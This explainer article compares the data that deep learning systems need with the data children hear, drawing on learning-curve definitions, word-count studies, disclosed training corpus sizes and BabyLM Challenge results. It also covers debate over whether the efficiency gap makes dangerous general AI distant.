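# Sample inefficiency of deep learning compared with human and animal learning

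## Sample efficiency and the argument built on it

Sample efficiency measures how little data a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. A child who can recognize giraffes after seeing one picture is more sample-efficient at that task than a program that needs a thousand. Deep learning, the family of methods behind almost all current AI, usually does badly on this measure compared with people and animals. Language models train on more text than anyone could read in many lifetimes, and self-driving cars have logged far more hours on the road than any learner driver. The efficiency gap is the ratio between the data a machine needs and the data a person or animal needs to learn the same skill.

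Engineers care about the gap because data cost money. People also disagree about what it implies for the risk from AI. Some writers take it as a sign that current methods lack an ingredient of general intelligence. If they are right, a general agent (a system that can competently pursue goals across most of the tasks people do, including unfamiliar ones) may be a long way off, and so may any threat it would pose. Others think the gap is mostly an artefact of bad comparisons, or that it is real but makes little difference to the risk.

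### Measuring it

Plot a learner's error on new cases against the number of examples it has trained on, and the result is a learning curve. Viering and Loog (2021), in *The Shape of Learning Curves*, define the curve by the expected error over all possible training sets of size n, because a single lucky or unlucky set can mislead. Call that expected error R(n). The number of examples a learner needs to reach error e is then

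$$n(e) = \min\{\,n : R(n) \le e\,\}$$

and the efficiency gap between a machine and a person is the machine's n(e) divided by the person's. *Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency* (2021) uses the same idea upside down, with sample efficiency as 1 divided by the number of samples an algorithm needs for a given score on a given task. Its reason for fixing the score and counting the samples is a good one. Twice the score in a game may not mean twice the skill, whereas twice the samples for the same score plainly means half the efficiency.

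Someone has to choose e, and the choice can change which learner counts as more sample-efficient. In an invented example, learner A's error after n examples is 1/n^(1/4), and learner B's is 10/n^(1/2) once n passes 100. A learns quickly at first and then improves slowly, while B starts badly and overtakes A at 10,000 examples.

| Error to reach | Examples A needs | Examples B needs | B's need ÷ A's need |
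|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16 | 400 | 25 |
| 20% | 625 | 2,500 | 4 |
| 10% | 10,000 | 10,000 | 1 |
| 5% | 160,000 | 40,000 | 1/4 |
| 1% | 100,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1/100 |

The ratio is 100e², so it can take almost any value, depending on the target error e. B is 25 times less efficient than A at a 50% error rate and 100 times more efficient at 1%. Averaging over the whole curve does not help because, as Viering and Loog point out, the usual average (the area under the curve) cannot show that two curves cross. Some learners also level off before reaching the target, which makes n(e) infinite. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, therefore recommends reporting the full curve alongside any single figure.

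Comparisons between people and machines seldom include full learning curves. They usually compare one number for a person with one for a machine, and the two may correspond to different levels of skill. A robotaxi, for example, has to drive better than a teenager who has just passed a driving test. The units also vary, since an "example" may be a word, a game, a mile or an hour. Even the same unit can hold different information, as an hour of driving does for a person and for a car's cameras.

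Sample efficiency is also separate from efficiency in compute (the amount of calculation a system performs), energy, parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) or time. A program that plays 100 real matches of a game, then replays each one 10,000 times in simulation, may need very few samples while using a great deal of compute and electricity. A program that runs 10,000 copies of the game at once for four hours finishes in an afternoon, but it accumulates more than four years of play. A network with more parameters often needs less data to reach the same error, so a developer can to some extent improve sample efficiency by enlarging the network.

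### How current systems learn

A deep learning system is a neural network, a large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on its parameters. Training adjusts the parameters slightly with each example to reduce the network's errors. For a language model, the first and largest phase of training is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict a broad body of text one token at a time (a token is about three quarters of an English word). Post-training then teaches the model particular skills and behaviour, partly by imitating answers written by human experts and partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries actions and those that earn reward become more likely.

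Reinforcement learning also needs many samples. In *The data black hole at the center of AI* (June 2026), Dwarkesh Patel describes how a model makes hundreds to thousands of attempts at one task, an automatic checker picks out the good ones, and training makes attempts like those more likely. A student might do the same textbook problem once or twice. The method also works only if the model already has some chance of finding a right answer, which is why companies first pay specialists to write out worked solutions.

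In-context learning changes no parameters. A user puts instructions or a few worked examples into the prompt, and the model learns the task from those.

The last term, the prior, causes most of the trouble. It means whatever a learner assumes or knows before it sees the data for a task. A person learning a new card game, for example, already knows what a turn is and that the goal is to win. A model entering post-training gets its prior from pretraining, while a model just starting pretraining has almost none beyond what its designers built into the network. With a good enough prior, even a mediocre learning method can appear to learn quickly.

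### Three amounts of data

People who argue about the gap often slide between three amounts of data without noticing.

The data needed to learn a skill from nothing includes all the data used until the skill is learned. For a language model, this means the pretraining text and all the data that comes after it. For a person, the amount depends on whether the count starts at birth or somehow includes evolution.

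Marginal data is the extra data an already trained learner needs for one more skill. A programmer learning another programming language needs only this data, as does a pretrained model learning to draft securities filings. Patel thinks models still do terribly by this measure. He says each skill takes at least hundreds of human experts to write sample answers, marking schemes and explanations of their reasoning.

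The data to adapt within a single session is the amount a learner needs to handle something new on the spot, such as house rules or the conventions of someone else's spreadsheet. Language models do this through in-context learning, and it is where they look best. One commenter on Patel's essay suggested, without offering a measurement, that models may already beat people at picking up a language from material in the prompt.

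The driving comparison shows how easily the amounts of data get mixed up. Second Thoughts' *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* compares a teenager's hundred hours or less of practice with the millions of hours logged by the cars of Waymo, a robotaxi company. But the teenager's hours are marginal data, added to a childhood of moving about in the world, while Waymo's total is much nearer to the amount needed to learn from scratch. Patel accounts for this by adding about 16 years of physical experience to the teenager's side, and still finds a gap of at least three to four orders of magnitude (factors of ten). Second Thoughts concedes that sample efficiency is probably "a crude label for a complex tangle of capabilities", and its own examples support this. Learning a new job takes marginal data, while working out the rule of an abstract puzzle from two examples is adaptation within a session,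 and a machine could be poor at one and good at the other.

### The argument

Laid out in steps, the argument from the gap to reassurance runs as follows.

1. Machines need vastly more data than people to reach the same skill.
2. The comparison is fair.
3. The gap reflects a missing ingredient that scaling (bigger models, more data, more compute) will not supply.
4. A dangerous general agent needs that ingredient.

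So such an agent is not imminent.

Premise 1 can largely be tested by counting. The evidence comes from counts of the words that children hear and models read, from experiments that train language models on about as many words as a child hears, and from comparisons of people, animals and machines in vision, games and driving.

Whether the comparison is fair depends on what counts as human training data. Counting everything a child sees and touches, or treating evolution as a very long training run, shrinks the gap or even reverses it. The abilities of people born blind or deaf are evidence about how much sensory data matters, and the small size of the genome limits how much information evolution could have passed on.

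Premise 3 makes two claims, and different evidence bears on each. The main evidence on whether size alone could close the gap comes from scaling laws, the fitted formulas that predict a model's error from its number of parameters and amount of training data. The evidence on whether an ingredient is missing comes from neuroscience and from tests of how fast pretrained models learn new tasks. Patel adds a circumstantial argument that data have driven most of the recent progress and that learning itself has barely improved. He infers this because open models, whose parameters anyone can download, trail the best closed ones by only about four months, and rivals can use a model's public interface to copy its outputs but not its training tricks. The inference is shaky, since tricks also spread through published papers and people who change jobs.

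Premise 4 is about what danger requires. Relevant evidence includes what inefficient systems already do at work, how they perform in fields where data are scarce, and whether they can automate AI research, including the search for the ingredient. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) addresses the last of these. An intelligence explosion is a runaway process in which AI systems build better AI systems, each step quicker than the one before. Forethought expects the first AI systems that do research to be worse than people at learning from few samples but stronger in other ways, such as speed and numbers. It argues that a shortage of data would slow every step by about the same proportion. If each step took 50% longer, the steps would still get shorter.

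The four premises support "not imminent" only if we also assume that nobody will find the missing ingredient soon. Scott Alexander disputes that assumption in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, May 2026). He relies on Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that the expected wait for the next event grows with the time since the last one. When he wrote, the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, was nine years old, and by his dating modern deep learning was sixteen. His figures fit a formula in which, a years after the last breakthrough, the chance of waiting more than another t years is a/(a + t). The median wait is then a years, and there is a 25% chance that the next breakthrough comes within a/3 years. This gives a median of nine years and a 25% chance within three for an advance as large as the transformer, and sixteen years and about five for one as large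 as deep learning itself.

This is a weak basis for a forecast, because each estimate rests on a single interval, and an advance as big as the transformer may not be the one that lets machines learn as people do. But the logical point still holds. The gap shows at most that something is missing, and anyone who wants to be reassured needs separate evidence about how long it will take to find.

### Who argues from the gap

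Yarrow Bouchard, who writes on the Effective Altruism Forum, comes closest to making the full argument. Bouchard argues that a system is generally intelligent only if it can learn new things quickly from a few examples, and that a large stock of inefficiently learned skills is no substitute because the world keeps changing. Bouchard thinks scaling will not fix this, partly because the large number of recordings needed does not exist for many kinds of work, such as psychotherapy. In late 2025 Bouchard put the chance of artificial general intelligence by the end of 2032 at well under 1 in 1,000. *AI Learning Efficiency*, an essay on Wellesley College's computer science site, makes a shorter version of the argument, observing that a four-month-old baby will learn to speak without requesting masses of text from Wikipedia.

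Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, accepts the first three premises but only partly accepts the fourth. He puts the gap in language at close to a millionfold and thinks people are on a different scaling curve. Yet he does not expect this to stop the automation of much office work, because companies can train models for common tasks in advance and recover the cost of an expensive training run over billions of uses. He does not extend this argument to jobs that bring unfamiliar problems every day. He counts software engineering among them and would bet on more demand for human software engineers in 2028 than in 2026. He leaves open whether inefficient systems could automate AI research. Replying to a critic under the essay, he wrote that the usefulness of today's inefficient models makes the prospect of efficient ones "far scarier and wilder".

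Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, shares the diagnosis. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he argues that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that language models lack. He offers the human brain as an existence proof. A small genome can specify its design, and the eight billion people who have one can learn whatever trade they take up. A person given an unfamiliar remote-controlled robot can operate it tolerably well within hours, without a research project. Byrnes is not reassured that language models lack this core, because he expects somebody to find it, perhaps suddenly and with little compute.

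*Dissolving the Deep Learning Sample Efficiency Gap*, a 2026 essay by Samuel Knoche on the forum LessWrong, makes the main opposing case and rejects premises 2, 3 and 4. Knoche argues that most of the gap comes from unfair comparisons, which set people with a lifetime of experience against networks that start blank, children with five senses against models that only read, and human brains against the much smaller networks that fit inside a car. Knoche expects methods that researchers already know in outline to close the rest of the gap, most of them by using more compute to save data. Knoche also argues that even a permanent hundredfold gap would not protect jobs or keep people safe.

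The two camps disagree less about premise 3 than they seem to. Knoche grants that "a few algorithmic ideas" are still missing, especially for learning on the job, but doubts they will be exotic. The camps disagree more about marginal data. Knoche stresses how quickly a well-pretrained model adapts to an unfamiliar notation or codebase within a session. Patel responds to arguments of this kind that a pretrained model still needs a hundred professors to learn a new programming language, while an educated person does not. Both observations can be true, because Knoche's is about adaptation within a session and Patel's is about lasting skills that developers train into the parameters.

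Byrnes and Knoche disagree about something they could test. Byrnes agrees that comparing thirty hours of driving lessons with Waymo's whole record is not comparing like with like. But he claims that no existing general-purpose algorithm could spend eighteen years on varied experience of the world and then learn to drive in thirty hours. Knoche puts the odds at about 60% that a much larger version of an existing game-playing system, given roughly two years of varied driving and a few ordinary additions, could learn to drive as well as a person. The system would need more than a thousand times the memory of the computer in a current Tesla.

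## How many words a child hears and a language model reads

The simplest evidence for the efficiency gap is the ratio of the number of words in a language model's training data to the number a person has heard and read. Estimates of this ratio range from about a thousand to a million because both numbers are less certain than they seem.

### Counting a child's words

To estimate how many words a child hears, researchers count the words in a sample of hours and multiply. In the older method, an observer visits the family with a tape recorder. The American psychologists Betty Hart and Todd Risley, whose 1995 figures many estimates still use, recorded 42 families for an hour a month, then spent four more years transcribing and coding about 1,300 hours of tape. An hour a month is a small sample, and the visits tended to fall in the early evening, when families talk a lot. Parents may also talk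 more when a visitor is listening.

In the newer method, the child wears a small recorder in a pocket all day, and software then estimates the number of words. This is hard because, as *Automated Analysis of Naturalistic Recordings in Early Childhood* (2025) notes, spoken words flow together with no clear acoustic marker between them. The best-known system, LENA, first picks out the stretches of adult speech and then estimates the number of words from the consonants and vowels. On 70 hours of recordings that people had also transcribed, its total was about 2% too low. But it counts only adults' words, discards speech that overlaps with other voices, and cannot tell talk addressed to the child from talk across the room.

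Between 2006 and 2009, 329 English-speaking families in the Denver area made more than 3,000 usable 12-hour recordings with this system. The average child heard about 12,700 adult words a day. Chang and Bergen (2021), in *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models*, round this to 13,000 and get 19 million words over the first four years.

Michael Frank, a psychologist at Stanford, works from transcripts instead. Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, takes 42 children whose recordings researchers had transcribed by hand, and finds an average of 1,537 words an hour. He assumes 12 waking hours a day, or about 365 a month:

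$$1{,}537 \times 365 \approx 561{,}000 \text{ words a month}$$

That makes about 20 million words by the third birthday. This estimate assumes that adults talk at the same rate whatever the child's age, which four other sets of recordings support for ages 8 to 36 months. The hourly rate is about 50% higher than Denver's, which is decent agreement for two such different methods. Frank estimates that children hear between 100,000 and 1 million words a month, depending on the child, with an approximate upper bound of 30 to 40 million by age three.

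After that age, the figures are mostly extrapolated. The BabyLM Challenge, a competition to train language models on small amounts of text, allows entrants up to 100 million words, its rough estimate of how many a child has heard by 13. Extending Frank's monthly average to the same age gives 88 million. Dwarkesh Patel estimates 200 million by adulthood, assuming 2,000 words an hour, which would require about 15 hours of language a day for 18 years. *Cross-situational learning of large lexicons with finite memory* (2018) estimates 142 million over a similar period at 1,800 words an hour for 12 hours a day, but only 32 million at 600 words an hour for 8 hours a day.

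Reading can add as many words as speech. Frank (2023), in *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models*, estimates that reading two or three books a week adds about 10 million words a year, so a keen reader might have taken in 400 million words from speech and reading by age 20. His lower bound for a 20-year-old who heard little talk at home and did not read is 30 million.

### Differences between families and cultures

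Dupoux (2016), in *Cognitive Science in the era of Artificial Intelligence*, converted the results of four studies into words a year. Well-off American families averaged 11 million in one study and 18 million in another. Poorer urban families averaged a little over 3 million, and families in a Mayan village 4.5 million. The quietest family averaged 0.46 million and the most talkative 25.7 million, a 56-fold difference. Dupoux warns that the conversions rest on guesses about waking hours and word length. The groups were also tiny, some with only six families. In the much larger Denver sample, children of college graduates heard only about 24% more words than the rest, so the older figures probably overstate the threefold gap between rich and poor, though individual families still differ widely.

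The count also depends on whether it includes overheard speech. The Tseltal Maya of southern Mexico seldom talk to their infants, who ride on their mothers' backs. Foushee and Srinivasan (2024), in *Infants who are rarely spoken to nevertheless understand many words*, cite an estimate that Tseltal children under three hear 3.6 minutes an hour of speech addressed to them and 21 minutes addressed to someone else. At Dupoux's rate of one word every 400 milliseconds, the directed speech comes to about 540 words an hour, far fewer than Frank's American average. Including overheard speech raises the total to about 3,700, more than twice that average. Pauses make both figures somewhat too high.

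Other small-scale societies look similar. *Children Learn Best From Their Peers* reports 3.9 minutes an hour of directed speech among the Shipibo-Konibo of Peru. It also cites 3.1 minutes for children of Yélî Dnye speakers in Papua New Guinea, who hear another 36 minutes an hour of speech around them. Tsimane' infants in Bolivia may get only about one minute of directed speech an hour, according to *Infant-directed input and literacy effects on phonological processing*. But Scaff, Casillas and colleagues (2024), in *Characterization of children's verbal input in a forager-farmer population*, found that the estimate of a Tsimane' child's total input quadruples when it includes overlapping and background sounds as well as near, clear speech.

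Children learn from at least some of what they overhear. Foushee and Srinivasan showed Tseltal infants, on average 11 months old, pairs of pictures while a caregiver named one of them. For all eight pairs of common nouns, the infants tended to look longer at the named picture. In a second experiment, the infants also knew some of the honorific terms that Tseltal adults use to greet one another, although nobody greets infants with them. A count of only the speech directed at children therefore leaves out some of the words they learn from.

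Anthropologists report that children in these communities reach basic language milestones at about the usual ages, and children in quiet American homes also learn to talk. The average child therefore probably hears more speech than a child needs to learn a language, though nobody knows how much more.

### What developers disclose

Developers who release a model's parameters often also publish the size of its training set. In 2026 the published sizes ranged from 8.5 trillion to 33 trillion tokens.

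*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) gives the highest counts, 32 trillion tokens for the smaller of two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and 33 trillion for the larger. *K2-Horizon* (2026), from a university in Abu Dhabi, describes a 22-trillion-token corpus used for four of its six models. The largest of the six was trained on 15.1 trillion tokens in its main pretraining and another 1.9 trillion in a later stage, for a total of 17 trillion. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) gives the same total. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes the selection of 10 trillion tokens from a pool of 20 trillion for a Korean model. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) gives the lowest count, 8.5 trillion tokens for another Korean model with 688 billion parameters, but calls the model competitive with leading open models.

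These totals are in slightly different units because each developer splits text into tokens in its own way. *Motif 3* (2026) reports 12.5 trillion tokens and estimates that the same text would make more than 15 trillion with any of the other methods its developers compared. Some of the text is also synthetic, meaning that software generated it, often by having another model rewrite a document or work through a problem. Synthetic text accounts for about 10 trillion of K2-Horizon's tokens. It is debatable whether yet another rephrasing of the same fact is new data, though children also hear plenty of repetition.

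Most developers say much less about what the tokens contain. The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage* notes that DeepSeek names no specific datasets or licence sources, and DeepSeek mentions only public and licensed data in its model card. K2-Horizon is an exception, since its developers released the pretraining data. Many companies with closed models do not even publish a total token count, so Patel's figure of tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens for frontier models is an estimate. The top of that range is well above any figure in these reports.

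### Working out the ratio

If T is the number of training tokens and W the number of words a person has met, then at three quarters of a word per token

$$\text{exposure ratio} = \frac{0.75\,T}{W}$$

K2-Horizon's corpus of 22 trillion tokens comes to 16.5 trillion words, which is 825,000 times as many as a three-year-old who has heard 20 million words. The table gives the same comparison for a 13-year-old, using BabyLM's figure, and for Frank's keen 20-year-old reader. It also includes the smallest and largest disclosed training sets.

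| Person | Words met | A.X K2 (8.5 trillion tokens) | K2-Horizon (22 trillion) | DeepSeek-V4's larger model (33 trillion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-year-old | 20 million | 320,000 | 825,000 | 1.2 million |
| 13-year-old | 100 million | 64,000 | 165,000 | 250,000 |
| Reader of 20 | 400 million | 16,000 | 41,000 | 62,000 |

The ratio of words a model reads to words a person hears varies 20-fold with the choice of person and about fourfold with the choice of model. Less typical choices widen the range. For example, a three-year-old at the bottom of Frank's range has heard 3.6 million words, and DeepSeek's larger model has read nearly 7 million times as many. Converting tokens to words introduces a smaller error. A token averages about three quarters of a word in written English, but when Frank prepared 24 million words of conversation with children for a model, they became 47 million tokens,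 or about half a word per token.

Patel's ratio of "close to a million fold" for a person at adulthood is at the high end. He counts 200 million words and treats each word as a token, so a ratio of a million would require a model trained on 200 trillion tokens. The largest disclosed training total gives a ratio of 165,000. He may be right about models whose totals are undisclosed, but 100,000 is a better round number for an adult based on the disclosed ones. Frank's 2023 paper estimated the gap at three to five orders of magnitude, but the best-known training sets were much smaller then.

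### What the ratio measures

Excluding material that no child learns, such as computer code, scientific papers and dozens of foreign languages, answers a common complaint about the comparison but lowers the ratio surprisingly little. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026) gives the mix for Llama 3, a 2024 model from Meta with 15.6 trillion training tokens: roughly 50% general knowledge, 25% mathematics and reasoning, 17% code and 8% multilingual text. Keeping only the general knowledge halves the ratio, to about 15,000 for the 20-year-old reader.

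A developer who wants a model to know an enormous range of facts has to supply text that mentions them, but a child doesn't need all that text to learn grammar. The efficiency gap should therefore be measured by the data needed for one skill. If a finished model has the skill, its corpus was enough, but a hundredth of the corpus might have been enough too. Likewise, a child may have mastered a piece of grammar long before the age at which someone counts the words the child has heard. The ratio of the two totals is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on the gap. If the finished model still cannot do something a child can do, the true gap for that skill is larger than the ratio of totals.

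Total word counts can be a misleading measure of sample efficiency. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, had about 500 billion training tokens, and DeepSeek's larger model had 66 times as many. The number of words children hear has not changed, so the ratio of a model's exposure to a child's has also grown 66-fold, even as models have become far more capable. The ratio grew because developers chose to buy and generate more data, so its growth does not show whether models learn any less from each token.

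GPT-3 also allows a rough version of the proper comparison. It could do some in-context learning, which Frank compares to children working out the rules of a new board game. By his bounds, a five-year-old has heard between 6 million and 60 million words. GPT-3's corpus has 375 billion words, about 6,000 to 60,000 times as many. For DeepSeek's larger model, the ratio for the same child is about 400,000 to 4 million. Choosing a specific skill and an early model that had some of it therefore reduces the gap by nearly two orders of magnitude, to about four. The match is loose, because GPT-3 failed at things most five-year-olds can do and knew a great deal that they don't.

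Different skills also need different amounts of data, even for the same network, so a single ratio of words read to words heard cannot describe them all. Feng, Tan and Frank (2026), in *Baby Scale*, trained small language models on transcripts from the homes of 20 English-speaking children. In one design, models trained on a single family's transcripts picked the grammatical sentence of a pair 55% of the time on average, where guessing gives 50%. With all the families' transcripts pooled, about 20 times as much text, the score rose to 67%. Scores on a test of everyday knowledge about the world stayed at 50%.

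Models and children also take different tests, which makes the comparison even harder. Frank points out that researchers usually give models complex reasoning problems and give children simple tasks with plenty of help. He expects some gap to remain under fairer testing, because adults could pass most of the tests given to 2023 models after encountering only a tiny fraction as much text. That is good evidence that people need less data for a wide range of skills. Measuring how much less would require finding the smallest corpus a model needs to match those skills, and developers of frontier models have little reason to look for it.

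## What language models learn from a child's worth of words

Academic researchers limit a model's training text to roughly the amount a child hears, then measure which skills the model acquires. The largest project of this kind is the BabyLM Challenge, which has run every year since 2023.

### How the BabyLM Challenge works

Entrants to the BabyLM Challenge train a language model from scratch on at most 10 million words (the Strict-Small track) or 100 million (the Strict track). At Frank's average rate, a child hears 10 million words in about 18 months. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) lists the sources of the corpus that the organisers supply. Of the 100 million words, 29 million come from CHILDES, an archive of transcribed conversations with children, 26 million from children's stories, 20 million from film subtitles and 15 million from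 a simplified Wikipedia. Nearly all the rest is adult conversation. Entrants may use other text instead, within the same word limit.

Until 2025, teams could also run the model through the text as often as they liked. The organisers now allow ten passes, because they noticed in 2024 that more passes gave better scores, which favoured teams with more computers, and because no child hears the same sentence hundreds of times. A Strict model can therefore process up to a billion words, counting repeats. Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026), in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax*, think even this is generous, because a child hears each sentence once. The organisers had argued earlier that people can keep learning from their memories of what they heard. Bazin and colleagues reply that nobody has justified treating that as equivalent to another pass through the data.

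The main grammar test, BLiMP, has 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical detail, such as "the cats sleep" and "the cats sleeps". A model gets a pair right if it assigns the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. EWoK, a test of world knowledge, similarly compares plausible and implausible scenarios. GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, includes deciding whether one sentence follows from another and answering yes-or-no questions about a passage. Since 2025 the organisers have also scored human-likeness, for example by checking whether people read more slowly the words a model assigns low probability, and whether the model forms the past tense of invented verbs as people do.

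For GLUE, entrants first train the model further on up to 10,000 labelled examples of each task. The organisers tried to replace this step with a prompt, but found that models trained on so little text could not reliably learn in context. They cite evidence that the internal circuits for in-context learning develop only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, roughly 20 to 40 times the larger BabyLM budget. In-context learning, the ability that makes today's models look most sample-efficient, therefore seems to need far more text than a child hears.

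### What the models score

The models learn a good deal of grammar from very little text. According to Bazin and colleagues, the 2023 winner scored 80% on BLiMP after training on 10 million words. The 2024 winner, GPT-BERT, scored 81% with 10 million and 86% with 100 million. Individual adults score close to 90%, and pooling the judgments of 20 adults gives 96%.

GPT-BERT is trained both to predict each word from the words before it, as GPT models are, and to fill in hidden words from the text on both sides, as BERT models are. Filling in hidden words works better on small corpora, perhaps because each pass hides different words, so the model gets a new task from the same sentence. It is less like listening, though, because a listener has to wait to hear the rest of the sentence.

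In 2025 some entries came close to a 70-billion-parameter Llama model from Meta on BLiMP. If that model belonged to the Llama 3 generation, which was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, its training text was more than 100,000 times as long as that of the 100-million-word entries. The extra text therefore improves scores very little on this test. It helps more on GLUE, where the small models scored below both Llama and people, even after training on thousands of examples of tasks that a person could start after reading the instructions. Charpentier and colleagues also describe a study of conversational rules, such as being relevant and saying enough, in which models trained on 100 million words did much worse than children.

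The average scores on the 2025 language tests, leaving out human-likeness, also allow a comparison between better design and more data.

| Training text | GPT-2, a plain baseline | Best GPT-BERT baseline | Best new entry in the challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million words | 49.1 | 57.3 | 58.3 |
| 100 million words | 55.4 | 63.0 | 58.4 |

GPT-BERT did better with 10 million words than GPT-2 did with 100 million. Both used the standard corpus and made ten passes over their training text. By this measure, changing the design and training helped more than using ten times the data. The organisers deliberately kept GPT-2's training simple, so some of the difference may come from tuning. In the 100-million-word track, no new entry beat the previous year's winner. The best new entry finished 4.6 points behind and used diffusion, a method in which the model learns to restore text with varying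 amounts hidden.

Changes to the network or the training objective have helped more than curricula, which present easy text before hard text. Curricula were again the most popular approach in 2025, but Bazin and colleagues report that ordering text by sentence length, variety of vocabulary or grammatical complexity has not improved scores consistently. Using the model's errors to guide training works better. The 2025 winner on 10 million words, for instance, hid the words that were hardest for the model to predict. Using more compute did not reliably raise scores in either of the two main tracks that year.

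The 2026 round added a track for English, Dutch and Chinese, and BabyLM now lets entrants in the main tracks use images and feedback from a larger "teacher" model. Using a teacher weakens the comparison with a child, because the teacher was usually trained on far more text than a person encounters in a lifetime. Scores posted before the workshop in Budapest show that models learn unevenly from 10 million words. *Looped GPT-BERT* (2026) uses the leaderboard as of 21 July to compare the GPT-2 baseline with a 12-million-parameter model that saves parameters by reusing its layers.

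| Test | Guessing | GPT-2 | Looped GPT-BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar pairs (BLiMP) | 50% | 65.2% | 71.2% |
| World knowledge (EWoK) | 50% | 50.6% | 49.1% |
| Applying facts about a category to an invented member of it | 50% | 51.8% | 51.0% |
| Keeping track of which objects are in which box | 20% | 19.1% | 15.8% |

Both models have learned some grammar and almost nothing else that these tests measure. More text helps a little. *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) reports that the best world-knowledge score in the 100-million-word track was 59.5% when the paper was written.

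Grammar scores are lower than in 2024, probably more because of the competition's rules than the methods. *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) gives 80.75% as the best English BLiMP score posted at the time, compared with 86% for GPT-BERT, the 2024 winner. GPT-BERT had no limit on passes over its training data, and it replaced two thirds of the standard corpus with educational web pages and textbook-style writing.

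### Models trained on individual families

The transcripts behind *Baby Scale* are closer to what a particular child hears than a mixed corpus of film subtitles and encyclopedia articles is. They come from cameras that children between 6 and 36 months old wore at home. The 20 families supplied between about 1,000 and 725,000 tokens each and 2.8 million in total, which is at most five months of an average child's input at Frank's rate. Feng and colleagues' models learned some grammar from the transcripts but no measurable world knowledge. The researchers kept only test questions whose words all appeared in the transcripts, so unfamiliar vocabulary cannot explain the failures.

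Models trained on similar amounts of text from different families differed in score by several points. Mixing text from several families while keeping the total amount fixed did not consistently improve scores. The standard GPT-2 scored 58.1% on grammar when trained on about 730,000 tokens from one family's transcripts, 59.6% with the same amount from two families, and 56.6% with the same amount from all twenty.

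To test the effect of more text, the researchers also trained models on 10 to 200 million words of invented conversations between children and caregivers, written by GPT-4, a much larger OpenAI model. Scores on all four tests then rose roughly with the logarithm of the amount of text, including the world-knowledge scores, which had not risen with real transcripts. The invented conversations may cover more subjects than talk at home does. They also contain some of what GPT-4 learned from its enormous corpus, so they are a poor guide to what a child could learn from the same number of words.

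The researchers also tested whether words that are hard for children are also hard for the models. For each word on a standard vocabulary checklist, they compared the probability a model gave it with the age at which half of children say it. The abstract emphasises a correlation, but none of the models' probabilities predicted that age better than a count of how often the word occurs. The models may therefore resemble children only in that both learn common words first.

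### Children speed up

Frank (2026) compares the shapes of the two learning curves. The study starts from a simple picture of word learning in which each word is a bucket, each hearing adds a drop, and a child learns the word when its bucket is full. Rare and difficult words take longer, but if the drops never change size, each hearing counts as much at 30 months as at 12.

Frank allows the drops to grow. Let P be the probability that a child says a given word at age t, in months. Then

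$$\log\frac{P}{1-P} = \xi + \kappa\,\log\frac{t}{18} + \log H - \delta$$

Here δ is the difficulty of the word, ξ is how efficiently the child learns to begin with, and H is a constant for waking hours in a month. The exponent κ (kappa) matters most, because the odds of saying the word, P/(1 − P), grow in proportion to t raised to the power κ. Children hear words at a fairly steady rate, so age stands in for the amount of language heard. If κ is 1, the drops stay the same size and doubling a child's experience doubles the odds. If κ is above 1, later experience counts for more.

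For a word that a child has an even chance of saying at 20 months, the difference is large:

| Age | Chance of saying the word if κ = 1 | Chance if κ = 12 |
|---|---|---|
| 16 months | 44% | 6% |
| 20 months | 50% | 50% |
| 24 months | 55% | 90% |
| 30 months | 60% | 99% |

Frank fitted the model to vocabulary checklists for 1,841 children between 8 and 36 months old, whose parents had marked, on at least three occasions, the words their child said. Three groups of children were American, one was Norwegian and one was Japanese. The average κ ranged from 10.6 to 13.3 across the groups, and the fitted distributions gave 99.5% of children a κ above 1. When κ was forced to equal 1, the model spread the learning of the checklist words from 5 months to 254 months (21 years), although parents had reported nearly all of it before the age of three.

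Frank trained a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 on up to 24 million words from CHILDES, about what a three-year-old has heard, and measured each word's surprisal, which is high when the model gives the word a low probability in its context. During training, each word's surprisal falls along an S-shaped curve. The steepness of that curve against the logarithm of the amount of text is in the same units as κ, and the steepness values clustered around 1.

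That first test followed models through repeated passes over the same text, whereas a child hears new language as they get older. Frank therefore trained another 180 models, each until it stopped improving, on 18 nested samples ranging from half a million to 24 million words. Their learning didn't accelerate either. Their error followed a scaling law in which each doubling of the text, from any starting size, removed about a fifth of the error that more text could still remove.

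Frank estimated the two values of κ differently, one from what children say and the other from a model's probabilities, so they may not be comparable. But fitting the S-shaped curve to the children's data as well still gave values of 8.2 and 10.2 for two of the American groups. Averaging over children who learn a word at different ages flattens the curve, and correcting for that brought the estimates back close to the original ones.

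The difference in shape is probably real, but its cause is much less certain. Children's memory and processing speed improve over these years, and children can use words they already know to work out new ones. Since κ reflects all of these, a high value does not show that children have a better learning rule. Frank describes the evidence as statistical fit, not the result of an experiment. Parents' reports measure how much a child talks as well as how many words the child knows.

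The value of κ also depends on the starting point, which the formula sets at birth. If useful experience with words began at ten months instead, going from 20 to 24 months would increase a child's experience by 40% rather than 20%, and the same growth in vocabulary would need a κ of about 6.5 instead of 12. That is still far above 1, but the size of the exponent is only a rough estimate.

The models were also small and trained on little text. Larger models develop in-context learning, which might show up as acceleration if anyone measured κ over billions of words. Frank's result applies to ordinary training on about as many words as a child hears.

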